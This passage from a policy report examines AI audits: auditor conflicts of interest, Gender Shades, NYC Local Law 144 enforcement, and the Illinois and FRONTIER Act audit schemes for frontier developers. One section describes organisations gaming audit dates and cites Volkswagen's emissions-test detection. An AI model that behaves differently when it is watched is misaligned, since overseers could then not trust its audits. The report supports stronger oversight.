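For a model that affects people's health or liberty, a yearly audit with a written list of triggers for another audit is a sensible minimum. Continuous tests can cover the few measures where a delay in finding a problem would do the most harm.

### Weaknesses of audits themselves

The organisation under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion may lose next year's contract. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, argues that auditors have their reputation to protect, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it had approved Enron's accounts. But the need to protect its reputation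 did not stop the firm from approving them. Public audit offices avoid this problem because the bodies they audit don't choose them, but they may lack technical staff. ANAO said in 2025 that it was still building the skills for technical audits of AI, though 56 Australian public bodies had told it that they used AI.

When an organisation restricts the auditor's access, the opinion should list what the auditor asked for and did not get. Without that list, readers may assume the auditor examined everything relevant.

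Organisations can also prepare for the audit date by clearing a backlog of alerts, writing missing reports or postponing a risky update until the auditor has left. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor can sample from the whole year, check when each document was created, and compare performance in the weeks before the visit with the rest of the year. Some visits can also be unannounced.

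### Whether audits lead to correction

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misclassified the gender of 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rates for those products had fallen to between 2% and 17%. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%.

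This suggests that public criticism of named products can lead to fast repairs, and that competitors do not necessarily make the same ones. But nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos products in 2018, so they may have improved too. The three audited companies also knew what kind of photographs the test used, and may have improved more on those than on other kinds.

Official audits have also had effects. The Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec after the inspectorate's findings. In recent years, by GAO's count, US agencies have carried out roughly 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. These figures are harder to interpret because they cover every subject GAO audits, and because an agency can carry out a recommendation to write a monitoring procedure without any model improving.

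New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a legal duty to audit can achieve. Under the law, enforced since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to select staff must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require the auditor to check whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

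For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law. Many may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside the law's definition, for instance because a person has the final say.

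In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A mandatory audit law therefore needs a definition that outsiders can check, a public list of the organisations it covers, and a regulator that looks for missing audits.

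### Proposals for frontier AI developers

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models when its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress, licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess the very largest developers on an ongoing basis. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines these developers as companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

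| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The law's rules on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Timing | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with access to records at any time |
| Main evidence | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance and internal controls | Framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation |

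A framework describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks, which the federal bill defines as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The audits therefore cover little of a model's ordinary performance after release. None of the three columns includes a duty to grade a sample of live answers or report an error rate. The closest requirements are to report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours, and to send the government regular summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A developer whose model gave worse answers for a month, as Claude did in 2025, could pass an audit under either scheme if the fault did not affect catastrophic risk.

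The yearly audits are mainly opinions on controls. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Supporters of licensed verifiers want to go further. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* likens the verifiers' work to a crash test of the product and contrasts it with an audit of whether the company kept its word. Its author works with Fathom, which developed and promotes the licensing model. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology and that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world results. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the law. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent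 audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits. NetChoice, a technology trade association, says in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies face penalties of up to $3 million. It adds that auditors can't measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and that money spent on compliance is not available for research. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more favourable to outside assessors because they could reduce conflicts of interest, but agrees that it is very hard to build evaluations that measure what they should.

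NetChoice's objection to vague terms is weaker against a yearly compliance audit. If a framework commits the developer to running a certain test before each release, an auditor can check whether the developer ran it. The objection is stronger against the licensed verifiers, who would have to weigh a model's benefits against its chance of causing a catastrophe. The shortage of qualified auditors may ease before 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has passed laws to develop standards for verifiers and to register AI auditors, and Virginia is studying a licensing system.

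Both schemes try to protect the auditor's independence. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the results. The federal bill has the same rules, but under both bills the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which would make it difficult for anyone to check the auditor's work later. The Illinois law gives the state no explicit right to see an unredacted report.

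The federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), goes further with licensed verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by reporting every possible weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

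Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time of events. Missing test records caused the same problem on a smaller scale at the American tax agency.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act would restrict state laws on the same subject, including Illinois's, so the Illinois audits may never take place if Congress passes it before 2028.
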